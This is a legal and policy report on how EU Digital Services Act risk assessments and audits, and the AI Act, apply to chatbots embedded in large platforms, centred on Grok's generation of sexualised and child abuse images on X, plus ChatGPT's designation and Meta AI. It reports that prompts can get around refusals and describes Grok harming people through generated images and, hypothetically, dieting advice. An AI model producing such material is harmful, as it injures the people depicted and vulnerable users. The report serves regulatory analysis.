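# Digital Services Act risk assessments and audits applied to chatbots built into platforms

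## The audit system for large platforms and the chatbots built into them

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, built the chatbot Grok into its service in 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. At least 23,000 of these were child sexual abuse images, according to the legal scholar Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). In January 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of sexualised images before it deployed the feature (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

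The duty to assess comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online intermediaries, meaning companies that carry, store or search what other people publish. It requires the largest of them to study the harm their services may do to society, reduce it, pay an outside firm to check their compliance each year, and publish the results. Its drafters had feeds, adverts and users' posts in mind. The regulation came into force on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several of the companies it covers have since added chatbots to their apps and search pages. These chatbots generate their own text, and their operators can change how they behave within hours. Whether yearly assessments and audits work on such products is an open question.

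### Two tiers of duties

The DSA's lower tier of rules applies to online platforms generally, with exemptions for the smallest firms. A platform must let people report illegal content, give users reasons when it removes their posts, and hear complaints about those decisions. National authorities enforce these rules, and each member state has a lead regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator.

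The upper tier applies to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission enforces the rules against these services itself, and a final finding of a breach can bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

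A service enters the upper tier only when the Commission adopts a decision designating it, normally based on user numbers that the company reports. If the Commission relies on other evidence, the company has ten working days to respond. Under Article 33 of the regulation, the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission ends a designation once the service has stayed below the user threshold for an uninterrupted year. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon both challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed.

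The first designations, listed in the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), covered 17 platforms and two search engines, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Twitter, Google Search and Bing. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the total reached 28 on 31 August 2026. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, the first AI chatbot it has classified this way. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

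According to the European Commission's July 2026 list, X has 115.1 million monthly users in the EU, Snapchat has 102 million, Facebook and Instagram have 259 million each, and Google Search has 364 million. The companies supply most of these figures, and the Commission takes no position on how they count users.

### The risks that a provider must assess

Article 34 requires each designated provider to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The duty extends to "related systems", which are systems connected to the service, including algorithmic ones. The DSA has no general definition of a systemic risk. It has four categories, and every assessment must include all of them:

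- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and the media, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

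The last three categories cover "actual or foreseeable" effects, so the provider must assess effects it can foresee as well as those that have already occurred. The categories also overlap. In the Grok case, the European Commission cited illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, all from one set of image features.

Article 34 also requires the provider to examine each of several factors that can raise or lower a risk: its recommender systems (the software that chooses and ranks what a user sees) and other relevant algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and how it enforces them, its advertising systems, and its handling of data. The provider must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, for example by automated accounts, and differences between regions and languages. The list does not name generative AI, so a chatbot can be covered only as "any other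 relevant algorithmic system" or under the general wording on design and functioning.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where the national coordinators and the Commission work together, lists generative AI features built into the largest services among the factors that can aggravate risks to minors. It mentions concerns about chatbots' effects on children's mental well-being and about the spread of child sexual abuse material. The Board adds that its report is not guidance on how to comply.

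### One yearly cycle

The cycle starts with the **risk assessment**. A newly designated provider must complete its first by the day its duties begin, four months after notification, and then at least one a year. It must also complete one before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Each assessment must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national coordinator on request. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the regulation), providers should also use the best available scientific evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

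Article 35 then requires providers to mitigate the risks they have found, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to those risks. Providers must pay particular attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights. The article sets no calendar deadline. It lists eleven types of measure as examples, and many suit chatbots as well as feeds, such as changing a feature's design, testing and adapting algorithms, verifying users' ages, and strengthening internal testing and supervision. Another is prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that a person could mistake for real.

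The provider must then undergo an **independent audit** at least once a year, at its own expense. Under Article 37, the auditor checks compliance with all the obligations in the DSA's third chapter, including those on risk assessment, complaint handling and advertising records, and with any codes of conduct the provider has joined. The provider chooses the audit firm, but the firm may not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the preceding twelve months, and may not do so in the following twelve. The firm also may not have audited the provider under the DSA for more than ten years running, and its fee may not depend on the result. The provider must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

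The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. If the auditor could not examine something or reach a view, the report must explain why, which auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. The Commission's supplementary rules on audits, available on EUR-Lex, require a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that no error or omission has gone undetected. They also align the audits with the yearly cycle of risk assessments.

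If the opinion is not positive, the provider must adopt an **audit implementation report** within one month of receiving the recommendations, setting out what it will do about them. If it declines to follow a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the breach.

Article 42 requires the provider to send the risk assessment, the list of mitigation measures, the audit report and the implementation report to the Commission and its national coordinator without undue delay once they are complete. The cycle ends when the provider publishes these documents, which it must do within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information or details that would endanger the security of the service from the public version, but it must give the regulators the full version and the reasons for the cuts. The European Board for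 Digital Services says that ad hoc assessments should also be published.

More than a year can pass between a risk assessment and its publication. The first group of services, designated in April 2023, had to assess their risks by late August of that year, and 19 services published their reports in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Several more rounds have followed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a case about scam adverts, refers to Meta's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) links to a full list of this year's documents.

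### How an embedded chatbot is made

The chatbot that a user sees is a stack of components, and a harmful reply can originate in any of them.

A chatbot starts with a base model, a neural network that a developer has trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may well respond to a question with more questions. To correct this, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, use a certain tone, and refuse certain requests. An unusual or persistent prompt can sometimes get around these tendencies.

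The operator then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator might use it to set the chatbot's name and personality, keep answers short, or forbid certain subjects. It is ordinary text, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes, whereas fine-tuning usually takes days or weeks and a new base model takes months.

The chatbot combines a language model with filters and tools. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the user's request, the reply or both, and block what they recognise as forbidden. Tools let the chatbot search the web, fetch posts from the platform, remember earlier conversations or send a description to an image generator. A tool can introduce a risk that the language model alone does not have. For example, a chatbot can describe a person in crude terms without any tools, but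 it needs an image editor to alter a photograph so that the person appears undressed.

The last layer is the platform. Its designers decide where the chatbot appears, whether it is on by default, whether a 14-year-old can open it, and who else sees the reply. Suppose someone tags a chatbot under a photograph on a social network and asks it to alter the picture. The platform collects the request, the photograph and perhaps the surrounding thread, and adds the system prompt. The model processes this input and calls the image tool. The filters check the result, and the platform posts it under the original photograph, where the person pictured can see it.

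Different companies may control different parts of a chatbot. Snap, for example, launched its chatbot, My AI, in 2023 using a model from OpenAI and added its own instructions and safeguards. Below, "model update" means any change to a chatbot's weights, system prompt, tools or filters that can alter its behaviour, whichever company makes it.

### Where users meet the main chatbots

X users can open Grok in its own window or bring it into a public thread by tagging it. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), Grok was deployed in 2024, and its functions include generating text and images and providing context for users' posts. Meta AI is available in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where people can reach it through the search bar or open a chat with it as they would with a friend. My AI appears in Snapchat's list of conversations,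 among the user's contacts.

Google Search places AI-written summaries above its links and offers a conversational mode beside them, and Microsoft has built its assistant Copilot into Bing. ChatGPT differs because the chatbot is the main product and web search is one of its tools. Most people use it directly, in its own app or on its website.

### Chatbots and feeds compared

A feed shows a user posts that other people wrote, in an order the platform's software chooses. An embedded chatbot differs in ways that matter for assessing or auditing the service.

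| | Feed of users' posts | Embedded chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Other users | The provider's own system |
| Who can see it | Often many people | Often one person |
| Looking again | The same post has the same words | The same question can get different answers |
| Effect of one change | New ranking, same posts | New behaviour for everyone at once |

The first row concerns an old assumption of internet law, that platforms host or rank speech but don't help produce it. Under the EU's earlier rules, and still in part under the DSA, a platform is not liable for a user's illegal post if it removes the post promptly after learning of it. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* points out that AI tools also help to produce speech. The published assessments started from the older assumption. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many in the first round concentrated on content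 that users had made and gave too little attention to the platform's own design.

Anyone who comes across an illegal post can report it, and under Article 16 the report should give its exact location, such as a web address. In a private exchange with a chatbot, the user may be the only person who knows what the chatbot wrote and so the only one who could report it. That user may have asked for the content, or may be a child who does not recognise it as harmful.

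A chatbot's answers vary because the software usually chooses words partly at random. The language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software then usually draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Earlier messages and new search results also change the probabilities. Even rare failures will therefore occur with enough use. If a chatbot answers one in 10,000 requests of some kind harmfully, a million such requests will produce about 100 harmful answers, but a person who tries ten prompts will almost certainly see none.

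As for the last row, a new line in a system prompt can change what the chatbot writes in every conversation from then on. A platform can also change its ranking overnight for every user, which can greatly affect what people see but doesn't change the posts themselves.

When a user tags Grok in a thread on X, its answer becomes a public post that other people can share and that X's recommender system can show to more users. X has also been moving towards a recommender based on Grok, and in January 2026 the Commission extended an earlier investigation to cover that shift.

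## Which chatbots the Digital Services Act covers, and what the AI Act adds

The DSA does not mention chatbots. A provider must include a chatbot in its yearly systemic risk assessment if the chatbot is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated, or is a related system of one. The Commission can also designate a chatbot itself, as it did with ChatGPT. Providers of other chatbots have no systemic risk duties for them under the DSA, even if the chatbots cause harm.

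The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI models and the products companies build from them, applies alongside the DSA. It covers some chatbots that the DSA does not, but its duties mostly concern other risks.

### The operative words

Article 34(1) of the DSA covers risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems". *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) notes that the DSA does not define "related systems". Under Recital 84, providers should consider any system that may contribute to the risks, in particular recommender and advertising systems. Those examples predate generative AI, but the list is not exhaustive. Yaşar cites the legal scholar Martin Husovec for the view that the DSA does not list every part of a service that can create a risk. On this view, a chatbot is a related system if it can add to the risks on the platform, even if another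 company built it.

Whether a chatbot is part of the service or a related system makes little difference to the risk assessment, because Article 34 covers both. The distinction matters more elsewhere in the regulation. For example, the duty to handle users' reports of illegal content applies to the service itself.

Article 3(j) of the DSA, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries "to perform searches of, in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". A paragraph of prose can therefore be a search result. The AI Act supports this interpretation. Its *Recital 119*, as published by the European Commission, calls for a technology-neutral interpretation of the DSA and gives the example of an online chatbot that searches the web and works the results into its answer.

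### Whether the rules reach generated text

A company might object that the DSA concerns what users post, while a chatbot's output comes from the company's own software. The definitions give this objection some support. Under Article 3(i), an online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Article 3(k), in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, describes dissemination as making information available at the request of the user "who provided the information". Someone who asks Grok to undress the woman in a photograph has provided the photograph and the request, but the model produced the new image. Yaşar accepts that content from the platforms themselves "does not sit comfortably within this framework".

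A chatbot that writes its own replies to one person at a time hardly disseminates users' information to the public. That is a good reason not to treat it as an online platform in its own right, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of a risk assessment. Once the Commission has designated a service, Article 34 applies to the design and functioning of that service, regardless of who wrote the harmful material. The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, whoever its author is. The other risk categories concern effects on people and institutions, and a chatbot can damage a child's health without spreading anything to the public.

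It is less clear how the Act applies to private conversations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, interpret recital 80 to mean that illegal content must be disseminated, amplified or propagated to some degree before it becomes a systemic risk. An illegal image that only one user has seen may not meet that test. The provider would then have to assess private exchanges mainly for their effects on fundamental rights, minors and well-being.

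The objection could also expose the company that raises it to liability. The DSA protects a host from liability for information that its users provide, so a company that calls its chatbot's output its own gives up that protection for the output.

### Grok

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, acquired X in March 2025. Yaşar describes three ways to use Grok: tagging the @grok account in a public thread, opening a private chat inside X, and using the separate Grok website or app. Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, also divides the chatbot into three variants. X's first three annual reports did not assess Grok, but she concludes, drawing on corporate law, that X should have assessed it because it is either part of X's own service or a related system.

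This conclusion is easiest to accept for the @grok account, because its replies are public posts on X. It is nearly as clear for the private chat inside X, which has a tab in the same app and lets users post its output directly. Yaşar also notes that Elon Musk announced at the time of the acquisition that the two companies would combine their data, models, computing power, distribution and staff.

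It is less clear whether X's risk assessment must cover Grok's separate website and app. The same company runs them and X, with models from the same developer, and a user can make an image in the app and post it on X. But people can also use the app without ever opening X, and if Grok gives someone dangerous medical advice there, the advice doesn't add to the risks on X. The app's image tools are therefore more closely connected to X than its private conversations are, and it may be that only the tools belong in X's assessment. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use its Grok investigation to define related systems clearly, so that platforms cannot leave out integrated services at will.

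Designating the Grok app separately would settle the matter, but the app may have too few users. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of those users would have had to be in the EU for Grok to reach the 45 million threshold.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT is not part of a designated platform, so the Commission had to designate it directly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

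The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission's deadline for ChatGPT's first risk assessment is January 2027.

In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say they already argued for this idea in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. They report that since 2024 both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of online search engines.

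ChatGPT often answers without searching, which makes it difficult to classify as a search engine. Someone who asks it to improve a letter, or talks to it about a divorce, may get a reply that draws only on the model's training and the conversation. Hajdari reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and reasons that it qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience and that most people experience it as a chat. As far as they can tell, the designation decision does not separate the two functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

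OpenAI could argue that its duties stop at the search function, since only that function meets the definition in Article 3(j) and OpenAI's user figure counts only people who use search. This would have odd results. When a user asks how much of a medicine is safe to take, OpenAI would have to assess the risk of a wrong answer only if ChatGPT searched the web first, even though the same model writes the answer in the same window either way.

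Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system of the search function. Even if it is not one, they say, Article 34 lets regulators look at the model's design more broadly, because its training affects the information that search users receive. The related-system argument seems sound, since ChatGPT's search depends on the same model and interface as its chat. But the law does not settle the point, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

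The choice of category may also affect which risks OpenAI looks for. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, points out that search rules now apply to a system that generates answers as well as retrieving pages. An assessment modelled on those for search engines would examine which sources ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites, and how that affects news publishers. OpenAI must also assess its advertising system, which it announced for Europe a few weeks before the designation. These risks are real, but they are very different from those facing a user who confides in the chatbot every night for months. If plain chat is covered, OpenAI will also have to assess risks to that user's well-being.

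### Meta AI in WhatsApp

The Commission designated WhatsApp as a Very Large Online Platform on 26 January 2026, but only because of Channels, a feature that lets people broadcast updates to a broad audience. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) describes WhatsApp as another hybrid service. Channels is an online platform, while private messaging "remains explicitly excluded" from that definition. Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026) reports that Channels had 51.7 million average monthly EU users in the first half of 2025. Meta's additional duties began in mid-May 2026.

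The designation does not obviously cover private conversations with Meta AI. They are not channels, because nobody else can see them. They also do not fit well within the excluded messaging service, which the European Commission describes as one for sending messages and making calls "to other users", because Meta AI is software rather than another user.

Meta would have to assess Meta AI as a related system if it contributed to the risks on Channels, for example by recommending channels or drafting posts for channel owners. A teenager's private chat with Meta AI about self-harm, however, does not involve Channels.

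Facebook and Instagram also contain Meta AI, and Meta must assess it there. If that assessment leads Meta to retrain a model or tighten a filter that WhatsApp also uses, WhatsApp's users benefit. But Meta could use different instructions or filters in each app, so an assessment of Facebook would not show whether the WhatsApp version was safe.

The Commission could instead follow its reasoning on ChatGPT and designate Meta AI as a search engine, if the chatbot searches the web and enough people in the EU use it for that. The Commission is also pursuing a case about how Meta treats rival chatbots on WhatsApp, described in Techzine's *EU Commission targets Meta’s blockade of rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*, but that case does not concern what Meta AI tells its users.

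### A companion app below the threshold

Many companies sell companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character. Suppose one has two million EU users, its own app and no web search. It is far below the threshold for designation and is not part of a designated service, so the company has no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risks, pay for an audit or give data to vetted researchers.

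The lower tier of rules may still apply. If the company stores characters its users design, it is a host, and hosts of any size must accept reports of illegal content and explain their decisions to remove it. If users can also publish their characters for others to try, the app may be an online platform, unless publishing is a "minor and purely ancillary feature" under Article 3(i). The company would then also have to handle complaints about its decisions, unless it is small enough for an exemption. These rules would not require it to assess how its chatbot affects lonely or very young users.

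The threshold suits risks that grow with a service's audience, such as the spread of false claims before an election. It suits companion chatbots less well, because people may spend hours a day on an app with few users, and the harm to each of them can be severe.

### What the AI Act requires of models

The AI Act separates models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and a chatbot is a system that a company builds on such a model. Different companies may be responsible for each. For example, when Snap launched My AI, OpenAI provided the model and Snap offered the system.

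Every provider of a general-purpose model has transparency and copyright duties under Article 53. The heavier duties, in Article 55, apply only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also classify a model on other evidence. The provider of such a model must:

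- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can meet these duties. Hacker and colleagues list the risks it specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They write that companies that follow the code are presumed to comply. But the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, state that codes of practice grant no such presumption, although providers can rely on a code that the authorities have found adequate.

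The two laws also define "systemic risk" differently. The DSA lists kinds of harm. Under the AI Act, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread through products that others build. Hacker and colleagues criticise the first condition because older and simpler models can also do great damage. One of their examples is "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, which far less advanced image models can do. X must assess such images as a risk under the DSA, but they probably do not count as a systemic risk of Grok's underlying model under the AI Act.

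False answers also fit the DSA better than the AI Act. If an AI summary in a designated search engine invents a voting deadline, the DSA clearly covers the risk to elections. Hacker and colleagues find it hard to fit such errors into the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because the errors are not specific to the most advanced models and tend to become rarer as models improve.

The AI Act also has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Many ordinary uses of chatbots fall outside these rules. The July amendments postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

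### Telling users about AI

The AI Act's transparency rules apply to chatbots of any size. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI, and companies and professionals have had to label the deepfakes they make, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generated text, images, audio and video must also carry marks that software can detect.

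Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties.

These rules help most when someone might mistake AI for a person or a generated picture for a photograph. They do little for a user who has become attached to a companion chatbot despite knowing that it is software.

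### The ban on nudification tools

The most direct new rules for embedded chatbots are two prohibitions that the European Parliament and Council added to Article 5 of the AI Act. They took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that create child sexual abuse material, whether or not a real child is identifiable. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

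A company breaks the rule if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to create such material. It can also break the rule with a general chatbot, but only if both of these conditions hold:

- the system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes by the user;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

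The second condition matters for products like Grok because terms of use that forbid undressing people are not a defence on their own if the product still does it in response to an ordinary prompt. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The rule has no yearly cycle, so a provider may be in breach on the day a model update removes a necessary filter.

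The ban on intimate material covers realistic images that show intimate parts or sexual activity, but not realistic pictures of partly undressed adults whose intimate parts remain covered. It therefore leaves out some of what Grok did. Yaşar reports that in January 2026 X announced changes to stop the @grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The new ban would generally not cover a picture of an adult in a bikini, but the DSA still requires X to consider such pictures as a possible form of gender-based violence.

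The rule also prohibits deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, from creating the material with one. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law and other national remedies therefore cover someone who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a neighbour's photograph.

Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. This criticism is strong for Grok on X, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce these risks. The ban adds more elsewhere, because it applies to the separate Grok app, whether or not that app is a related system, and to a nudification app with a few thousand users, which the Commission could never designate.

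### How the two laws fit together

Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses the possibility that a company might have to assess the same chatbot twice. It places AI models and systems inside designated services under the DSA's "risk-management framework". The corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless the models are found to pose serious systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create duties.

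This arrangement assumes that the DSA assessment includes the chatbot. If a platform leaves its chatbot out, as X did with Grok, the company would get credit for work it had not done. Applying the presumption only to risks the provider has assessed would make more sense, but the recital does not explicitly include that condition.

Hacker and colleagues argue that giving priority to the DSA can work only if providers study the platform and the AI together. Microsoft, for instance, would have to go beyond safety tests of the model behind Bing's chatbot and examine how people find information once a chatbot is part of the search page, and what happens when one mistake reaches a very large audience.

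The July amendments continue to put the DSA first. For AI built into a designated service, or a chatbot that is itself designated, the European Parliament and Council call the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit "the first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the Commission staff who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion.

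However, the recitals allow the AI Office and the DSA team to use information that the other obtained for its own enforcement only if the company agrees. If xAI reported a serious failure of Grok's filters to the AI Office, the DSA team might have to obtain the same facts from X separately before it could act on them.

### Who supervises what

The July amendments also settled who enforces the AI Act against chatbots. The AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are designated services or are built into one. It also supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for certain sectors. My AI falls under the AI Office because it is built into Snapchat, and the separate Grok app does because xAI makes both the app and the model.

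To see what each law covers, suppose a 16-year-old tags Grok under a classmate's photograph on X and receives a realistic nude picture. In the following weeks, the teenager talks to Grok privately about dieting, and it encourages dangerous weight loss.

| Event | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grok posts the picture on X | The Commission's DSA staff can examine X's risk assessment and safeguards | The AI Office can enforce the ban on systems that create such material |
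| The teenager makes the picture in the separate app and keeps it there | The DSA applies only if the app is a related system of X | The AI Office can enforce the same ban |
| Grok gives the diet advice in its private chat on X | The DSA staff can examine how X assessed risks to minors and well-being | The AI Office can check that Grok discloses that it is AI, but no rule deals specifically with the advice |
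| Grok gives the same advice in the separate app | The DSA applies only if the app is a related system of X | The AI Office has the same limited role |

Neither law clearly deals with the last event. The AI Act prohibits some harmful manipulation, including by systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, and those prohibitions have applied since February 2025. But they apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator might struggle to show this if the chatbot simply agreed with whatever the teenager wrote.

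If the teenager used a small companion app built on a model from an unrelated company, a national authority would normally supervise the app under the AI Act. The AI Office would supervise only the model, and the model's developer would have no systemic risk duties unless the model was among the most advanced. Nobody would have to assess the companion's effect on its users before the harm occurred.

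## How platforms assess the risks of their own chatbots

When the DSA covers a chatbot, the company that runs it assesses the risks itself. Article 34 lists the harms to consider but leaves the method to the company. Companies usually use a scoring method from corporate risk management, in which staff grade each risk and the company's defences against it, then report the risk that remains. A platform can base its grades for users' posts on years of removals and complaints, but it has no such record for a new chatbot feature, so its staff have to estimate much more.

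### The scoring method

X (2025) explained its version of the method in its third yearly assessment, which covers July 2024 to June 2025. The company drew partly on United Nations principles on business and human rights, an industry framework, and a consultation by Ofcom, the British regulator. It divided the DSA's four categories into 13 risk areas, such as terrorist content and gender-based violence, and took the same steps for each:

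1. Estimate the probability of the harm, mainly from how often X suspended accounts, removed posts or limited their reach under the relevant rules.
2. Estimate the severity from its scope (how grave the harm is, especially for vulnerable groups), its scale (how many users it reaches, judged by the number of user reports) and its remediability (whether anything can restore the victim to their earlier state).
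3. Combine probability and severity into the inherent risk, which is the risk that would exist if X did nothing about it.
4. Grade the controls, meaning the policies, filters, moderators and reporting tools that X already has.
5. Multiply the inherent risk by a score for the controls to get the residual risk.

X then sorted the residual risks into three tiers to decide which to work on next. The first tier held critical and high risks, and the third held low or negligible ones.

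The residual risk depends heavily on whether someone rates the controls good or very good. Suppose staff grade a harm 4 out of 5 for both probability and severity, for an inherent risk of 16 out of 25. Good controls, scored 0.5, would leave a residual risk of 8, while very good controls, scored 0.25, would leave 4.

X's risk grades are hard to reproduce. X rated inherent risk as medium for both elections and public health, and graded its controls for both as "defined". Yet it rated residual risk as medium for elections and low for public health. More precise scores behind the labels may explain the difference.

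### One chatbot risk, step by step

Suppose X had applied this method in the summer of 2025 to a tool for editing photos with Grok. One obvious harm is a sexualised picture of a real woman made without her consent. In X's scheme, this falls under gender-based violence, which includes non-consensual nudity.

X would estimate the probability of harm from its enforcement figures. Those figures mostly count pictures that people uploaded and X removed, so they are a poor measure of how often Grok would agree to undress someone. X also removes fewer pictures when it puts less effort into looking for them, which makes the harm appear less likely.

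In grading severity, X rated the scope of gender-based violence as very high and non-consensual nudity as not remediable, and few people would disagree. Scale is harder to assess because X judges it by user reports, which led it to put the reach of gender-based violence at low to moderate. But a person who asks Grok for a non-consensual nude image is unlikely to report it, and the woman in it may not know that it exists.

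X graded its controls against gender-based violence as "defined". It considered many of them good enough for the better grade of "managed", but it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity. Combined with a high inherent risk, the "defined" grade left a medium residual risk. In other areas with a high inherent risk, such as consumer protection, X graded its controls as "managed" and rated the residual risk as low. A "managed" grade could therefore move Grok's image editing from medium residual risk to low, the lowest tier.

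Some of X's controls also suit uploads better than generated images. Hash matching, for example, compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with a database of fingerprints from known abuse images. The database does not include a picture that Grok has just made. Controls inside the chatbot would be more useful, such as training the model to refuse requests for abuse images or checking a picture before anyone sees it.

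X could also have measured part of the risk. Testers could have sent Grok 10,000 varied requests to undress people in photographs and counted how many succeeded. If 50 had, Grok's safeguards would have failed 0.5% of the time, and 200,000 similar requests a day would have produced about 1,000 pictures. That estimate is more specific than a grade of "medium", which could describe 100 pictures a day or 100,000. X would have had to guess the number of requests before launch, but it could have replaced the guess with a real count within days.

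### Why X rated child abuse material as low risk

Vergnolle criticises X for calling child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" in its August 2025 assessment and then rating its spread as a "low risk item". The low rating is for the residual risk, meaning what remains after controls. X rated the inherent risk as high and its probability as "likely to almost certain", but rated its controls as "managed", which brought the result down to the lowest tier.

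So the rating depends on the controls, and X's case for them is strongest for known images. It matched uploads against shared databases, suspended the accounts involved, and reported them to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material. It also described a system for scanning media more broadly, but removed most of the details from the public version. X acknowledged that new AI models might increase the risk, but wrote that no particular incident had changed the risk during the year.

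Vergnolle also finds that X treats the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. In 2025 X counted 381,592 monthly logged-in users under 18 in the EU, or 0.6% of the total, based on the ages that users gave. X used this figure to help rate the probability that minors would come across harmful content as "possible". This approach overlooks many of the children whom Grok could harm, because someone can use it to alter a photograph of a child who has no account.

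### Chatbots in the published reports

X's 2025 report is consistent with Vergnolle's finding that the company left Grok out. Its overview of X's features lists posts, Community Notes, audio rooms called Spaces, Communities, live video and the paid subscription, but no chatbot.

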